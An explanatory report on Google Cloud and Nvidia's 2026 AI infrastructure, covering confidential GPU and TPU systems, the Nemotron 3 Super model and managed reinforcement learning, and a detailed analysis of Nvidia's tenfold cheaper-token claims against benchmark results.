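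But the replies fit poorly with how companies sell the technology. Nvidia says infrastructure operators can't see or alter the data, but operators are the people who can open the servers. Confidential G4 is still a serious obstacle to remote intruders and curious administrators. For protection against Google's own technicians, a customer also depends on Google's locks, cameras and staff checks, which attestation reports don't cover.

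Researchers keep finding software flaws as well. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites examples including CipherLeaks (2021) and WeSee (2024). Manufacturers can usually fix these flaws with updates. Google's release notes list vulnerabilities in Intel TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and one in October 2025 in the AMD processor family that G4 uses.

### TPU 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a confidential system built on its own chips. It was one of two additions to that year's TPUs (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). TPU 8tx uses the same chip as TPU 8t, Google's training system, but has different CPUs and a lower-latency network. Google intends it mainly for confidential inference and some smaller-scale training, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026).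 Before this announcement, Google's confidential VMs couldn't use TPUs, so customers who wanted a confidential AI chip from Google had to use an Nvidia GPU.

The CPUs are AMD's, from the same generation as those in Confidential G4. The ordinary TPU 8t uses Axion, Google's own server CPU, and Google has not explained the switch to AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests a likely reason: Google's existing confidential VMs all run on AMD or Intel processors, and Google's security experts have already examined AMD's security firmware in depth. With Axion, Google would have had to build and test an equivalent first.

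According to AMD, the CPU checks each TPU's identity and security settings, then gives it direct access to the VM's protected memory. The Nvidia systems in the 2026 tests had to pass all data through a staging buffer, which caused most of their single-GPU performance losses. Yin and Wang expected direct access to reduce these losses, and it could explain Google's claim of a "near-zero" performance penalty for TPU 8tx. However, Google has not published key security details or any measurements that would allow a comparison with Nvidia's GPUs.

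Google will let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, argued that confidential computing lowers the risk of people on site reaching sensitive data, even in someone else's building. An interposer is also hardest to rule out there, because the people with access to the memory slots don't work for Google.

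## April 2026: Nemotron models and managed reinforcement learning

The fourth part of the April announcement was software. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super model became available on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which also gained a managed service for reinforcement learning (RL), or training a model on scored attempts at a task.

### Vertex AI under a new name

Customers use the platform to choose, adapt and run models and agents, and most of it had existed for years as Vertex AI. (An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database.) On April 22, Google renamed dozens of Vertex AI products. Vertex AI Training Clusters, for instance, became Managed Training Clusters. Google will release future Vertex AI features only as part of the new platform, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Cloud Next '26* (2026). The old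 name still appears in code, and TWIML reported that Google planned to keep the Vertex AI programming interface indefinitely.

The April additions were mostly for companies that run many agents at once. Google Cloud lists a registry of agents and tools, a gateway that controls what they can connect to, and a system that gives each agent its own identity.

The platform's catalog, Model Garden, has more than 200 models, including Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A developer can find Nemotron 3 Super there, train it further on a company's own data and deploy the result in Google's cloud. Nvidia also posts the model's weights on the public site Hugging Face, so the listing mainly saves customers the work of setting up the model themselves.

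Nvidia's four-bit version of the model should fit on the single 96-gigabyte GPU in Google's smaller G4 machines. It needs roughly 70 gigabytes, or somewhat more if some layers stay in larger formats. The 16-bit weights take up about 241 gigabytes and require several GPUs.

### Inside Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters, of which it uses 12.7 billion for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once. Nvidia describes the model in a technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026).

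Only a few of the model's 88 layers use attention, whose KV cache takes up more memory as a conversation gets longer. Each attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, based on the dimensions in the technical report. At two bytes per number, each of these layers needs about one gigabyte for a million tokens.

Nvidia replaced most of the attention layers with a more efficient design called Mamba-2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that a Mamba-2 layer keeps a running summary whose size stays fixed as the text grows. In this model, the summary takes about two megabytes per layer. But a fixed-size summary can lose details, so Nvidia kept some attention layers, which can access any earlier token.

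The remaining layers each hold 512 experts, and the router picks 22 of them for each token. In Nvidia's version, called LatentMoE, the model compresses each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts. This cuts the traffic between GPUs to a quarter for each expert used, and each expert has fewer parameters to read from memory. Nvidia used these reductions to include four times as many experts, which makes the model more accurate with about the same computing resources.

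The model also has a small extra component that drafts several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. This saves a lot of time because a single pass can produce several tokens. When the component drafted seven tokens at a time, the main model accepted an average of 3.45 per check.

Nvidia trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, the four-bit format behind the highest speeds it advertises for Vera Rubin. Those speeds are of little use in training unless models can learn in such a coarse format, and this run is good evidence that they can. Nvidia kept the most sensitive parts of the network, including the last 15%, in larger formats. Even so, by the end of the run, rounding had reduced the corrections for 7% of the parameters to zero. Late in the run, the engineers tried switching to eight-bit numbers for 1.6 trillion tokens, but the model did no better on their tests,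 so they stayed with four bits.

Much of the later training data came from other companies' models. Nvidia had them solve problems or operate software, then trained Nemotron to imitate the results. Many of these models were Chinese, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and several versions of Qwen. To train Nemotron to give answers people prefer, Nvidia built a scoring model from a Qwen model.

Nvidia released the weights under what it calls a permissive license. VentureBeat described them as "mostly open weights" that companies can use commercially. Nvidia also published more than 10 trillion tokens of training data and 15 reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score them. Nvidia trained the model on 21 environments, so outsiders can study most of the process but can't repeat it exactly.

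### Benchmark results, April and October 2026

Nvidia compared the model in April with two open-weight models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| Working in a command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
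| Customer service (Tau2 average) | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, no tools) | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| Using a million-token text (RULER) | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |

Qwen was better at most of these tasks, and Nvidia's main claim was about speed. With long answers, Nemotron produced up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second as GPT-OSS and 7.5 times as many as Qwen. The Qwen comparison favors Nvidia because the engineers ran Qwen at 16-bit precision, which is slower. They ran GPT-OSS with four-bit weights, so the 2.2 figure better reflects how much speed the design adds.

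By October, open-weight models had moved on. Nvidia's own table in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the successor with newer competitors, most of which have names that suggest their developers' smaller and faster lines:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | Tau2 Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 71.1 | 51.8 | 73.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 73.9 | 49.7 | 83.0 |
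| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.9 | 45.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 72.6 | 60.4 | 90.4 |
| Inkling Small | 75.3 | 56.5 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8 | 56.9 | 98.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 79.1 | 59.7 | 98.5 |

Even the improved Nemotron came last in two of the three columns. The model announced in April is presumably further behind, though the gap between the two Nemotrons is hard to measure. The same Qwen3.5-122B model scored 66.4 on SWE-bench Verified in April and 71.9 in October, so a different test setup may account for about half of Nemotron's apparent gain of 10.6 points.

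### The models that followed

Nvidia described the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it has the same design as Super and 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Lightning, a fast model with 30 billion parameters, followed in August.

On October 15, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is the same size as Super but can also interpret images. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Nvidia trained it with RL in 100 environments, nearly five times as many as its predecessor. Nvidia said the model was comparable to the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size. This holds for the two coding tests above, but not for the telecom customer service test, where it trails Ultra by ten points.

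Nvidia released a model called Bolt on the same day. It stores 74 billion parameters at two bits each, which takes about 18.5 gigabytes, so it can run on a PC graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia announced on December 1 that Nemotron 4 Super is due in early 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026).

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

A company that wants a model to fix bugs in its software could show it examples of good fixes, a method called supervised fine-tuning. With RL, the company needs only a way to tell whether a fix works. The cycle below uses the batch sizes and length limit from the main RL stage of Nemotron 3 Super's training:

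1. **Generate.** One group of GPUs, the generators, runs copies of the current model. They receive 256 bug reports and make 16 separate attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts. An attempt can be up to 64,000 tokens long, so one cycle can produce as many as 262 million tokens.
2. **Score.** Each attempt gets its own sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the company's code. The system applies the proposed fix and runs the tests. A fix that passes scores 1, and any other scores 0.
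3. **Update.** A second group of GPUs, the trainers, adjusts the weights. Nvidia used a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same bug. If 4 of 16 pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A passing attempt then counts as (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and a failing one as about −0.6. The trainers make the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely.
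4. **Send the weights back.** The generators need the new weights before they can make attempts with the improved model. For Nemotron 3 Super, that is 241 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers for every copy.

If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug. Nvidia therefore removed problems the model already solved consistently and sorted the rest by difficulty.

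### Where the hardware struggles

Generation causes the longest waits, because attempts differ so much in length. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 4,000 tokens takes 40 seconds and one of 64,000 takes almost 11 minutes. If the trainers wait for the last attempt, most of the GPUs sit idle for most of that time.

Moving the weights also takes time. At 400 gigabits a second, the speed available to each GPU in A4X, a single link needs almost five seconds to carry 241 gigabytes, though engineers can spread the transfer over many links. Google Cloud (2026) said that Thinking Machines Lab needs fast weight transfers for the RL work it does on Google Cloud's machines. Patil and Liang, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning on Google Cloud using NVIDIA NeMo RL*, call the trainers' wait for weights and attempts "data starvation".

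NeMo RL, Nvidia's free software for running this cycle, offers two ways to reduce the waiting. One is to put the trainer and the generators on the same GPUs, which shortens the path between them. Patil and Liang published two ready-made setups of this kind for Google's A4 machines, but only for small models. The larger setup trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs.

The alternative is to keep the two groups on separate GPUs and run them at the same time, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super. The generators never stopped, and they received new weights even in the middle of an attempt, so one version of the model could begin an answer and the next could finish it. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the model learns partly from attempts it would no longer make. Nvidia limited the problem by keeping the generators at most one version behind.

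Scoring mostly uses CPUs and memory, because hundreds of sandboxes run at once. Nvidia's sandboxes shared an operating system with the training software, so an agent that used a common command for closing programs could have shut down the training run. The engineers blocked such commands and added a monitor that stopped any agent using too much memory.

At about 1,000 GPUs, Nvidia began to see failures that had not appeared in smaller runs. Some were hardware faults that forced engineers to restart the entire job. Others occurred when one program checked that a network port was free, but another took the port before the first could claim it.

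### What the managed service takes over

The service that Nvidia and Google announced in April runs NeMo RL on Managed Training Clusters, groups of GPU machines that Google sets up for a customer. Nvidia says the service automates cluster sizing, failure recovery and job execution.

Cluster sizing matters because a poor split between generators and trainers wastes GPUs. If generating a batch takes three times as much GPU time as training on it, a cluster of 64 GPUs should use 48 for generating and 16 for training. With 32 of each, every cycle would take 50% longer, and the trainers would be idle two thirds of the time. The best split also changes during training if the model's attempts get longer. NVIDIA did not explain how the service sets the split.

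The clusters test machines for wrong results, low speed and memory errors. They can restart or replace a faulty machine and resume the job from its last checkpoint, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training clusters overview*. This helps with the hardware faults that Nvidia encountered, but replacing a machine would not fix a collision between programs. Customers depend on Nvidia and Google having already removed such bugs.

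Job execution means starting the programs on every machine and keeping them coordinated. Google tells customers who want this service to ask a sales representative for access to training clusters. The April announcement included no price or measurement of the time saved.

The customer still has to supply the tasks and a reliable way to score them, which can be the harder part. Nvidia found that training Nemotron in a single environment caused severe losses in other abilities, while training in all 21 at once gave steady gains. A company that trains a model only on its own bugs could make it worse at other tasks. The company can mix in environments that Nvidia has published, but then it pays for more GPU time.

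Google has a separate RL service for its own models, which has been in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash since June 15. Customers provide either a program or a model to do the scoring. They then use the tuned Gemini through Google's platform, as Google Cloud's *Quickstart* describes. A customer who trains Nemotron has the resulting weights and can take them elsewhere.

### Customers who adapt Nemotron

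CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, was Nvidia's main example in April. It uses Managed Training Clusters with Blackwell GPUs and three tools from Nvidia's NeMo collection to adapt Nemotron and other open models to security work.

NeMo Data Designer creates synthetic training examples. These probably appeal to a security company because real attacks are rare and customers' logs are confidential. Neither company has described CrowdStrike's data, but Nvidia's own use of the tool shows how it works. To teach Nemotron to write database queries, Nvidia generated requests in different styles for invented databases in 60 industries and added irrelevant tables as distractions. It then discarded queries with invalid syntax and used five AI judges to filter the rest, which left 96,500 examples.

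CrowdStrike then fine-tunes the models with NeMo Automodel and NeMo Megatron Bridge. Automodel trains models in the format developers usually publish them in, and Megatron Bridge converts them for Nvidia's software for very large training runs. Nvidia says the resulting models help detect and investigate threats faster, but neither Nvidia nor Google Cloud's abstract for a joint session at Next gives a measurement. Both accounts mention fine-tuning but not RL, so CrowdStrike's work is evidence that companies use the training clusters, but not that they use the new RL service.

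Two other projects show more clearly what adapting Nemotron involves. An outside team customized Nemotron 3 Super for Britain, and especially for Welsh, with about 712 million tokens, less than 0.003% of what Nvidia used to train the original. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists more than 80% of those tokens as recordings of command-line work, and only about 46 million as text from Welsh laws, parliamentary debates and chats. Lila Sciences, a biotech company, trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further to design recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. Its model reached 61% accuracy, ahead of OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-6 Astra, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). A small open model can evidently beat a leading one on a narrow task, though neither project is known to have run on Google Cloud.

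Nvidia also announced tools for robotics and industry. Omniverse is a set of software libraries for building digital twins, which are detailed simulations of places such as factories. Isaac Sim lets developers train and test robots in simulation before trying them in the real world. Both are on Google Cloud Marketplace, Google's store for other companies' software. Cosmos Reason 2 is a model that interprets what a robot or camera sees and helps plan what to do next. Customers can run it on Google's AI platform or its container service.

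### Why Nvidia gives models away

The best-supported explanation for Nvidia's free models is that they help sell its chips. Nvidia's *Open From Data Center to Desktop* says that anyone who wants to run agents on the company's hardware now has a suitable open model. 24/7 Wall St. calls the free material a loss leader. According to VentureBeat, systems with several agents can produce up to 15 times as much output as an ordinary chat, so even a very efficient model can increase demand for GPUs. Programmers can convert the open weights for other chips, but Nvidia has tuned these models for its own four-bit format.

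Recent events may have strengthened this motive. In *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, Martindale (2026) connects the December models with a fall in GPU rental prices in Asia that followed a US crackdown on chip smuggling to China. In this account, Nvidia wants customers to run models on their own hardware.

Nvidia also presents its open models as a way to advance "U.S. technology leadership", although Nemotron 3 Super learned a good deal from Chinese models. The aim may be sincere, and it is also useful to Nvidia, which needs Washington's approval for exports.

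Building models probably also helps Nvidia's engineers. The Nemotron team tried four-bit training on 25 trillion tokens and learned where it loses information, which is useful to know before customers spend far more on the same method.

### Why Google hosts a competitor to Gemini

Google earns money from the machines whichever model a customer runs on them. Lohmeyer said in the April announcement that Google wanted to let customers train and serve both frontier and open models. Hosting Nemotron was not unusual, since Google already offered Claude, a much stronger competitor to Gemini than Nemotron. Between June and October 2026, Google added new versions of Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse, DeepSeek and GLM.

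Google is also trying to sell the layer above the models. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) describes the platform as a control layer for many agents, with identity checks, audit trails and company rules. A company that manages all its agents through Google has a reason to stay with Google even if it changes models. But it would be less likely to sign up if the platform ran only Gemini.

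Google still favors its own models in some of its tools. Memory Bank, the part of the platform that lets agents remember earlier conversations, uses Gemini by default, and so does Google's agent for finding security flaws. Google's support for other companies' models can also be brief. In July, it gave three months' notice that it would stop hosting 16 open models, including some from DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta. Customers using them could move to a newer model or download the weights and run the old one themselves.

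## The claim of tenfold cheaper tokens, January to December 2026

The April announcement also included a claim that A5X would deliver up to ten times lower inference cost per token and ten times more tokens per megawatt than "the prior generation". NVIDIA repeated the claim in July.

The claim covers both tokens per megawatt and cost per token. Tokens per megawatt is the number of tokens a system produces each second for every megawatt of power, and it matters most to a company that can't get more electricity. Cost per token also includes the price of the hardware and the building. If a new rack costs more for each megawatt it uses, its cost per token falls by less than its output per megawatt rises. In February, NVIDIA nonetheless presented a tenfold cut in cost per token as the result of a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt.

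### The conditions in the footnotes

Nvidia first made the claims in January, about the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. NVIDIA gives most of the conditions in footnotes on its product page, and the write-up *Vera Rubin NVL72* adds the speed from a chart in Nvidia's launch material:

- Model: Kimi-K2-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.
- Length: 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output.
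- Speed: about 210 tokens a second for each user, for the claim about megawatts.
- Baseline: GB200 NVL72, the rack in Google's A4X.

Google had offered the newer GB300 rack in A4X Max since October 2025, so the comparison with "the prior generation" leaves out the best Nvidia machine Google's customers could already rent.

The speed is also unusually high. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, even 150 tokens a second is about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of leading models. An NVIDIA datasheet plots cost per token only for delays between about 20 and 40 seconds. If that is the time for a full answer of 8,000 tokens, the chart covers roughly 200 to 400 tokens a second and leaves out slower, more ordinary service.

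The inference figures are "subject to change" according to the footnotes, which don't specify whether Nvidia measured or projected them. In January, Nvidia was still starting up its first Vera Rubin systems, so the original figures were almost certainly projections. The product page still had the tenfold claims in November, although Nvidia had by then lowered the rack's memory and NVLink bandwidth.

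The datasheet also advertises ten times more tokens for a server with only eight Rubin GPUs, this time with 4,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. The figure is the same for two quite different machines, probably because it depends so much on the speed Nvidia chose for the comparison.

### Speed for each user against total output

A GPU can use the parameters it reads from memory for many conversations at once in each round of tokens. Adding users therefore increases total output, but each round takes longer, so each user's text appears more slowly.

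Tests of Vera Rubin NVL72 from November 2026 show how widely output varies with load. MLCommons, the industry group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, published the results, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of them. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times the 804 it produced with five requests. But each user received only 32 tokens a second, a fifth of the 161 they received with five requests, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

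Engineers draw this trade-off as a curve, with speed for each user on one axis and total output on the other. To compare two machines, they choose a speed and divide one machine's output at that speed by the other's. The ratio can change a lot depending on the speed they choose.

### Where a tenfold gain could come from

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model common in these tests, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At four bits each, a GPU has to read 18.5 gigabytes to generate one token for one user. That sets a ceiling on speed:

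- GB200, at 8 TB/s: 8,000 ÷ 18.5 = 432 tokens a second.
- Rubin, at the 22 TB/s Nvidia first advertised: 22,000 ÷ 18.5 = 1,189 tokens a second.
- Rubin, at its final 19.2 TB/s: 19,200 ÷ 18.5 = 1,038 tokens a second.

The gain is 2.75 times at the advertised bandwidth and 2.4 times at the final bandwidth. Rubin's four-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as GB200's, but the two gains don't multiply, because the slower of the two operations limits the overall speed.

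Much of the rest can come from holding the speed for each user constant. Suppose that every round on an older machine takes 5 milliseconds of fixed work, such as reading parameters, plus 0.05 milliseconds for each user. A newer machine does all of this 2.75 times as fast. The table shows how many users each can handle:

| Tokens a second for each user | Time available per round | Users, older machine | Users, newer machine | Gain |
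|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 10 ms | 100 | 450 | 4.5 times |
| 150 | 6.7 ms | 33 | 267 | 8 times |
| 175 | 5.7 ms | 14 | 214 | 15 times |
| 200 | 5 ms | 0 | 175 | No finite ratio |

At 175 tokens a second, the older machine spends almost the whole round on fixed work and has little time left to serve users. The newer one finishes the fixed work in 1.8 milliseconds, which leaves more than two thirds of the round. It can therefore serve 15 times as many people, even though no part of it is ten times as fast. The gains per megawatt would be smaller, since a Rubin GPU can draw about 1.6 times as much power as a Blackwell one.

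Real machines improve less evenly. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. However, Rubin GPUs need fewer back-and-forth messages to send data over NVLink, which shortens another fixed delay. Each Rubin GPU also has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 186 per GPU in the GB200 systems tested, so it can hold more conversations.

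The links between GPUs can greatly affect output even when the chips are almost the same. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that GB200 racks produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as eight-GPU B200 servers at 125 tokens a second for each user. Both use Blackwell chips, but the B200 servers had to send some of their traffic over a much slower network.

Rubin also has a new compressed format that could widen its lead. It stores each parameter as a three-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 parameters share a table. The format takes 3.125 bits per parameter including the tables, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4 including its block scale factors. In the DeepSeek example, the GPU would read 14.5 gigabytes per token instead of 20.8. Whether models stay accurate in this format depends on how well engineers choose the tables.

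### CoreWeave's measurement, July 2026

In July, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's hardware, published the first measurements from working Vera Rubin chips. It ran DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin NVL72 and GB200 NVL72 and compared their output at the same speeds per user. The difference was largest near the middle of the speed range, where Vera Rubin produced about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200.

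This result shows that real hardware can reach the advertised ratio, on a different model from Nvidia's. But the test was narrow. Ibarra and colleagues note that the peak was at about 150 tokens a second per user, and that each request was a single question with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. CoreWeave used a pre-production Dell rack that was not connected to other racks. SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers.

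Some of these choices probably worked against Rubin. Its extra memory and bandwidth should help more with larger models and long conversations, and its software was new. CoreWeave's runs also don't appear to use the zero-skipping feature behind Nvidia's 50-petaflop figure.

The baseline favored Rubin much more. CoreWeave said it had turned on all the major optimizations on both machines, but its GB200 results dated from 2025, and software had improved a great deal since then. Engineers raised GB200's output per megawatt more than fourfold over three months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026). Nvidia said the work involved more than 250,000 configurations and 1.4 million GPU-hours of testing.

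If a GB200 system produced 100 tokens in 2025 and Vera Rubin produces 1,000 with the same power, the ratio is ten. If better software then quadruples the GB200 system's output to 400, the ratio drops to 2.5. If better software also adds 50% to Vera Rubin's output, the ratio rises to 3.75. The real change at 150 tokens a second could be larger or smaller, because a software improvement rarely helps equally at every speed.

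Comparing two machines early in their lives is a reasonable way to judge a new design. But a customer choosing between them in July 2026 could run the newer software on GB200, and would have been misled by the 2025 baseline. Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared CoreWeave's Vera Rubin results with their own July measurements of Blackwell racks. The table gives Vera Rubin's output per megawatt as a multiple of each baseline:

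| Tokens a second for each user | GB200 with 2025 software | GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 at low speeds | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't run this fast | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 can't run this fast | GB300 can't run this fast |

The 5.4 figure comes from the fastest speed GB300 can reach, at which it serves very few users. The introduction to the analysis gives the same figure for GB200, but according to the analysis's own data, GB200 can't run at 300 tokens a second.

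### From tokens per megawatt to cost

SemiAnalysis estimates what an operator spends to own and run each GPU, including hardware, electricity and the data center. Its July estimates were $1.84 an hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. The cost of a million tokens is the hourly cost divided by the number of tokens a GPU produces in an hour, times a million. A Rubin GPU producing 237 tokens a second makes about 853,000 an hour, so a million tokens cost $4.18, the figure Ibarra and colleagues give for serving each user 350 tokens a second. No Blackwell rack in the comparison could reach that speed.

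Rubin costs almost twice as much per hour as GB200, so it has to produce almost twice as many tokens per hour to match GB200's cost per token. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with GB200 running July's software and found Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper per token at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and three times cheaper between 200 and 250. Even against the 2025 baseline, Rubin's cost advantage peaked at about eight times, below the claimed ten.

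### The MLPerf results, September 2026

MLPerf Inference is a set of benchmarks with common rules, so companies have less freedom to choose favorable conditions. Nvidia first entered Vera Rubin NVL72 in the September 2026 round, in the preview category for systems not yet on general sale. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300.

That was the best of six results. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists all of them, with the number of GPUs in each system. Some Blackwell entries used 288 GPUs, or four racks, so the table compares output per GPU. The last column combines the GB300 comparison with SemiAnalysis' July estimates of ownership cost.

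| Test | Required speed | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 | Estimated cut in cost from GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | None | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | About 12 tokens a second for each user | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | About 67 tokens a second for each user | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL, offline | None | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 18% |
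| Qwen3-VL, server | Answer within 12 seconds | 2.6 times | 1.9 times | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | Answer within 1.5 seconds | 7.3 times | 3.7 times | 60% |

A tenfold reduction in cost is a 90% cut. None of these tests shows a cut close to that, and the estimated saving over GB300 is small for offline work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. The gain of 7.3 times is less certain than the others because the GB200 entry used only 16 GPUs.

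The results fit the much smaller advantage that Ibarra and colleagues found below 100 tokens a second. They don't contradict CoreWeave's tenfold gain, which was found at more than twice the speed that even the interactive DeepSeek test requires. *Vera Rubin NVL72* had predicted in January that most ordinary workloads would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on GB300. The prediction was close for the offline tests and a little low for the DeepSeek tests with time limits.

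GB300 was improving as well. In April, NVIDIA reported that one partner had raised its output on the DeepSeek server test by up to 2.7 times in six months. Four linked GB300 racks produced 1.56 million tokens a second on the test in the April round, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*, and 2.03 million in September. Vera Rubin's 2.3-fold lead would have been threefold against the April result.

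### Thirtyfold claims for AI agents

Fixed tests with one question and one answer poorly represent the work of AI agents, which reread a growing record of their work at every step. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis released AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) collected an initial set of 393 sessions for *AgentX*. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of that input can come from the KV cache of earlier steps.

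On the day of the release, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported a far larger gain than Nvidia had claimed for A5X. In Nvidia's own AgentX tests, Vera Rubin NVL72 produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 and cut the cost per token to as little as 1/35. SemiAnalysis had yet to review the results.

Nvidia made the 30-fold comparison at 160 tokens a second per user, according to its technical post. The GB300 curve ended below 180 and Vera Rubin's reached about 280, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. GB300 was therefore near its limit at 160, where the ratio between the two systems grows very quickly. The figure is useful to a company whose agents need this speed, but it is of little use for judging performance on slower work.

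The claim of tenfold cheaper tokens is harder to explain. Rubin GPUs are more expensive, so in SemiAnalysis' earlier comparisons, cost per token falls by a slightly smaller factor than output per megawatt rises. If the same proportion held, a 30-fold gain in output per megawatt would cut costs about 28-fold. Nvidia may have used different costs, or taken the maximum gains in output and cost at different speeds.

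A system that generates tokens quickly can also be slow to produce the first one. At 160 tokens a second, an answer of 413 tokens takes 2.6 seconds to generate. If the user first waits five seconds, the answer takes 7.6 seconds in total, an effective speed of 54 tokens a second. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's tuning of its Blackwell systems often favored generation speed over a fast first token. AgentX now has an experimental measure that combines the two.

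In November, Nvidia entered Vera Rubin in MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that tests systems under a range of loads. Koparkar (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that it delivered "more than 10x generational gains in throughput per watt" for agents. This is better support for the tenfold claim than Nvidia had in April, at least for agents and output per watt. In MLPerf's training results, released the same day, Vera Rubin's gain was at most twofold.

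### What a customer pays

These are all costs to the operator, and they assume that the GPUs are busy. Nvidia's example for GB300 uses $2.65 per GPU-hour and 6,000 tokens a second, which works out to about 12 cents per million tokens. If the GPU is busy for only half of each hour, the cost doubles to about 25 cents. A company with few users at night may therefore save much less than it would expect from a benchmark.

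A customer who rents A5X pays Google's price, which also has to cover Google's other expenses and profit. The customer saves money per token only if output rises proportionally more than the price. If A5X cost twice as much per GPU-hour as A4X Max, the customer would pay about 14% less per token with the gain from the DeepSeek server test, but about 14% more with the gain from the offline test.

Customers who buy tokens from an AI company are another step removed from the hardware, because that company sets its own prices. When GPUs are scarce, neither the AI company nor the cloud provider has much reason to pass on the full saving. Nvidia told operators in August that cost per million tokens "determines the profit margin", so it expected operators to keep at least some of the saving.

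## June to December 2026: A5X from first customer to general availability

When Nvidia and Google Cloud announced A5X, the best-known AI labs renting Nvidia hardware from Google, Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI, were using the previous generation, A4X Max, a bare-metal machine built on GB300 racks. A London startup became the first A5X customer in June 2026, and Google later promised general availability for November.

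### The labs on Blackwell

Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, used A4X Max for Tinker, its service for customizing open-weight models. Customers write a training program and run it on an ordinary computer. The program sends examples and instructions to Tinker, which does the heavy calculation on its GPUs.

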